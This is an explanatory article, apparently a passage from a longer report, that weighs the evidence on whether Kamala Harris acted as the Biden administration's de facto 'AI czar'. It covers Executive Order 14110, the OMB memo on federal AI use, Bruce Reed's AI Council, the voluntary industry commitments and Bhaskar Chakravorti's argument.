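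A veterans' hospital might therefore have been able to use a diagnostic tool that didn't meet every requirement, if the department's chief AI officer found sufficient grounds for a waiver. Harris's summary didn't mention waivers, which is unsurprising in a short announcement. O'Brien (2024) reported them in *U.S. agencies must show their AI tools aren't harming people* and noted that some of the rules exempted intelligence agencies and the Defense Department.

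The memo stayed in force for about a year. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day back in office, but that did not by itself cancel what agencies had done under it. On 3 April 2025 his OMB director, Russell Vought, rescinded the Biden memo and replaced it with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* found the new guidance similar to the old.

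## Who had authority over AI policy, and how much influence Harris had

Biden made his deputy chief of staff for policy, Bruce Reed, responsible for coordinating AI policy across the government. Harris had no comparable written authority. She did have influence, and people who worked in the White House credit her with the idea for the voluntary commitments, but most of that praise dates from her presidential campaign.

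### The officials named in Executive Order 14110

*Executive Order 14110* (Biden, 2023) divided work on AI policy among the heads of existing departments and offices. The Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST, had 270 days to write guidelines for developing AI safely and for "red-teaming", in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. The Secretary of Energy had to build tools to check whether AI models could produce output that posed nuclear, biological or chemical threats. The directors of OMB and the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the president's science office, had to work out what AI expertise the government most needed to hire.

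The Secretary of State was given most of the diplomacy, and was to lead efforts to build an international framework for managing AI's risks and encourage allies to support promises like the voluntary commitments. Harris spoke for the United States in London and at Bletchley Park that week, but the State Department had the continuing responsibility.

In section 12 of the order, Biden created the White House AI Council to coordinate agencies' work on AI, from forming policies to carrying them out on time. The order made the deputy chief of staff for policy, the post Reed held, the council's chair. It lists 28 other members, including 14 heads of cabinet departments. Harris is not among them, but her chief of staff is, with the same standing as the other listed members.

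Reed convened the council on 29 January 2024, according to that day's White House *FACT SHEET* (2024). Agencies reported that they had finished every task due within 90 days. They had used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over private industry, to make developers of the most powerful AI systems report safety test results to the Commerce Department. Nine agencies had sent the Department of Homeland Security their assessments of AI's risks to critical infrastructure. Reed was still involved that September, when he and Zients attended a meeting with AI and power companies about data centers, according to the White House (2024).

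Reed therefore did the coordinating work that people usually expect of a czar, but he could not command departments, as people imagine a czar can. Section 13 preserved the departments' legal authority and OMB's budget functions, much like the clause in Obama's order on urban affairs. The president had ordered the departments to carry out their tasks, and Reed's job was to keep the work on track.

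The order is weaker evidence about Harris's role in the six months before Biden signed it, when the AI council did not exist and she was meeting company heads. If she was ever a de facto czar, it was probably during those months.

### Biden's other AI advisers

Harris was not Biden's only adviser on AI in those months. In March 2023, his science adviser and OSTP director, Arati Prabhakar, took a laptop into the Oval Office to show him what the technology could do, according to Levy's *The Behind the Scenes Techno-Wizardry of Arati Prabhakar* (2024). That was two months before Harris met the chief executives.

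Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown University professor who had joined the White House in 2021, became Biden's special adviser on AI in June 2023, according to the host of a podcast on Audioboom. Trump's later orders used almost the same title for David Sacks, whom Trump openly called a czar. By title alone, Buchanan had a much better claim to the label than Harris. He also spoke for the White House on the day Biden issued his executive order on AI. In Popular Science's *Here’s what to know about President Biden’s sweeping AI executive order*, he compared AI policy to a decathlon, "where we don't get to pick and choose which events we do".

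Credit for the order went to many people. Karen Kornbluh, who directed the National AI Office, "led implementation" of it, according to her Silicon Flatirons biography, *Amb. Karen Kornbluh*. Reed called Elizabeth Kelly, an adviser at the White House National Economic Council, a "driving force" behind it. But he said this when the administration was announcing her as head of the AI Safety Institute, as The Washington Times (2024) reported, and such announcements call for praise.

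Even Barack Obama had a part in AI policy. Landers and Barr (2023), in *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order*, report that he met AI industry leaders and members of Congress, and that Zients called his advice "critical". The White House gave this kind of praise freely, so a statement that Harris was "a leader" on AI establishes little without details.

### Where the voluntary commitments came from

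The most detailed testimony about Harris's influence concerns the voluntary commitments. It comes from FedScoop's *Harris likely to combine Biden AI policies with Silicon Valley-informed approach*, published in summer 2024, when she was about to become the Democratic nominee. Two unnamed people with direct knowledge of White House operations told FedScoop that Harris and her office had been leaders in getting the commitments. One said she had "mobilized the White House" to get them early and had followed up regularly.

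FedScoop also reported that Zients, the White House chief of staff, had told the New York Times the commitments were Harris's idea. Ami Fields-Meyer, a former senior policy adviser to Harris, credited her with having "secured" them.

These witnesses had reasons to be generous to Harris. Fields-Meyer had worked for her and shared in her successes. Zients was still running the White House for a president who had endorsed her. The unnamed sources may also have worked for her. But Zients was well placed to know where the idea came from, and he gave her credit he could have claimed for himself, since he had helped to announce the second round of commitments.

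In July 2023, when the first seven companies signed the commitments, the administration described Harris's part more modestly. Biden (2023), in *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence*, recalled that "Kamala and I met with these leaders" in May. He said she was traveling to Florida that day and mentioned her meeting with civil society groups, but did not call the commitments her idea. Axios (2023) interviewed Zients and Reed separately about the commitments, and its short article does not mention Harris. A year later, the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2024) on Apple's decision to join credited Biden and Harris jointly with receiving the first 15 companies' commitments.

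None of this contradicts Zients's account. Presidents often announce their staff's ideas without saying who thought of them. Harris had also used this method before. As California's attorney general, she got companies including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Facebook to agree to let people read an app's privacy policy before downloading it. It is plausible that she suggested something similar for AI.

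Aides to Biden and Obama said Obama helped lay the groundwork for companies to sign on, according to The Blaze, a conservative outlet summarizing an NBC News report. That could be true even if Harris proposed the commitments. She probably did propose them, or at least pushed for them early, but there is much less evidence that she negotiated their terms.

### Harris's influence on the executive order

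Harris also seems to have pressed for Executive Order 14110 to be ready sooner. In a Politico article of 1 November 2023, reprinted in Tech Oversight Project's *FLASHBACK* (2024), an unnamed White House official says she asked colleagues in June for a timeline that would get the order done "as fast as possible". Several officials told Politico that she wanted to have announcements and a finished order to present on her trip. Biden signed the order two days before her London speech, which fits their account.

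The officials were promoting her trip when they said this, and the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, reprinted the article in July 2024 to promote her record. Even if the story is accurate, it shows that she influenced the schedule more than the contents. She had to ask colleagues for a timeline, so she was probably not running the process. Zients also told Landers and Barr that Biden himself had directed the team to move fast.

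Lisa Gilbert of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, described Harris as influencing the substance of AI policy. She told FedScoop that Harris had "worked closely" with OSTP and others to focus staff on protecting ordinary Americans who deal with AI. Harris's London speech had the same emphasis, though Gilbert's group favored such protections and was pleased to have an ally.

Observers less attached to Harris were unsure what she had done. Matt Mittelsteadt, a research fellow at George Mason University's free-market Mercatus Center, told FedScoop that her leading role on some AI issues had been "inconsistent". He saw no sign that Biden had officially put her in charge of AI. He suspected that she led the meetings with executives because she already knew people in Silicon Valley, which she had represented as a senator.

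Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also found it hard to tell which policies Harris was responsible for. But in the institute's *Biden looks to preserve tech, cyber legacy with veto threat*, he guessed that she had been more active than Biden "in some sense" in forming them. An Associated Press account carried by Fortune (2023) suggests that Biden was quite active too. His Cabinet discussed AI at two meetings, and his session to review and finalize the order was planned for 30 minutes but lasted 70. Mittelsteadt and Thierer had less reason to flatter Harris than her former colleagues did, but they were outsiders working from the public record.

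### Chakravorti's case for a de facto czar

Bhaskar Chakravorti's *Foreign Policy* essay, republished by Digital Planet, is the fullest argument that Harris did a czar's work without the title. He first defines a czar as someone with "broad authority to coordinate and direct multiple agencies", but near the end he writes that czars "do not have executive powers" and depend on respect to bring people together. Harris can meet the second definition much more easily, and most of his evidence concerns it.

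His comparison with John Kerry, whom he calls a de facto climate czar, also does not support his case, because Kerry had a formal post as Biden's special presidential envoy for climate and Harris had no equivalent for AI.

His main claims vary in quality:

| Chakravorti's claim | How well it holds up |
|---|---|
| Harris was the most senior official involved as the White House framed and followed up the executive order | Biden finalized and signed it. Aides credit Harris with hurrying it along, but Reed chaired the council that coordinated the follow-up. |
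| She suggested and led the voluntary commitments | Zients supports the first part. Raimondo and Zients led the second round. Chakravorti's count of 15 companies was also out of date, because Apple had joined in July 2024. |
| She led US advocacy abroad for safe AI | She represented the country at the AI Safety Summit, but Biden gave the continuing diplomatic work to the Secretary of State. |
| She consulted consumer, labor and civil rights leaders | She did, but holding a meeting does not require authority over any agency. |
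| The White House achieved a long list of things "under her stewardship" | His examples include test facilities at the Energy Department and rules from OMB. Biden's order assigned the test facilities to the Energy Secretary, and OMB's director signed the rules. |
| Ten foundations committed about $200 million | Harris deserves much of the credit for asking, but the money was private. |
| She was the most senior official behind the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights | Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of OSTP, led its creation. |

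The Blueprint is Chakravorti's weakest example. The White House introduced this set of principles for designing and using AI in October 2022, seven months before Harris met the company heads. In the remarks FedScoop published, Nelson praised Harris's "very sophisticated approach" to technology but did not credit her with the Blueprint. Because a vice president outranks everyone in the executive branch except the president, Harris could, by Chakravorti's reasoning, be the most senior official behind almost anything the administration did.

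Chakravorti also points out that people had made deepfakes of Harris and that she had long-standing ties to the technology industry. These might have helped her understand AI better, but they are not evidence that she coordinated policy on it. His essay makes a good case that she was an effective public representative and could bring people together, but it does not show that she directed agencies, which his own first definition requires.

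### The executive order Harris supposedly led

The July 2024 New York Times article that described Harris "as AI czar" also said she "led a White House executive order" on how the federal government would use and develop AI, according to the opening reposted in Telecomlive's *A Kamala Harris presidency could mean more of the same*.

This probably confuses Executive Order 14110 with the OMB AI memo. Harris announced the memo's rules for agencies, but the memo was not an executive order. Biden's order covered federal use of AI along with many other subjects, including workers' rights, privacy and the safety of private companies' models. The White House's *FACT SHEET* (2024) on the memo explained that OMB wrote it in line with that order, so a reporter could easily confuse the two. In December 2020, before Harris took office, Trump signed an order specifically about federal agencies' use of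 AI.

Biden signed the order and OMB's director signed the memo, so Harris did not formally lead work on either document. The Times also says in the same passage that Harris brought four chief executives to the White House "to agree on voluntary safety standards", but their companies made the commitments two months after that meeting.

### How Harris has described her role

Harris described her role more modestly than some of her admirers did. In *Statement by Vice President Harris on the Executive Order*, Harris (2025) welcomed a new order on data centers in her last week in office. She recalled that she had "laid out a vision" for AI while representing the United States at the summit "in London", again getting the summit's location wrong. Representing the country and setting out a vision are fair descriptions of what she did, but neither amounts to running AI policy.

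The Washington Examiner's *Kamala Harris releases memoir explaining 107-day presidential campaign* (2025) reported that her campaign memoir, *107 Days*, came out on 23 September 2025. Katie Couric Media's *Kamala Harris Shares How She *Really* Felt About Biden’s White House* quoted an extract published beforehand, in which she complained that it had been "almost impossible" to get credit from Biden's team for her successes. The complaint was about her vice presidency in general. If it is fair, it might help explain why White House officials said so little about her when they announced the commitments in 2023, though she has an obvious interest in people believing it.

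In October 2026, Harris told an audience at the Asan Institute for Policy Studies in Seoul that the window for putting AI safeguards in place "is shutting". Shim (2026), in *Kamala Harris warns window closing for AI safeguards, urges US-China cooperation*, reports that she named three existential dangers: threats to cybersecurity, weapons that use AI, and AI that people can no longer control. She also wanted Washington to work with China on international rules. She is not known to have called herself the AI czar.
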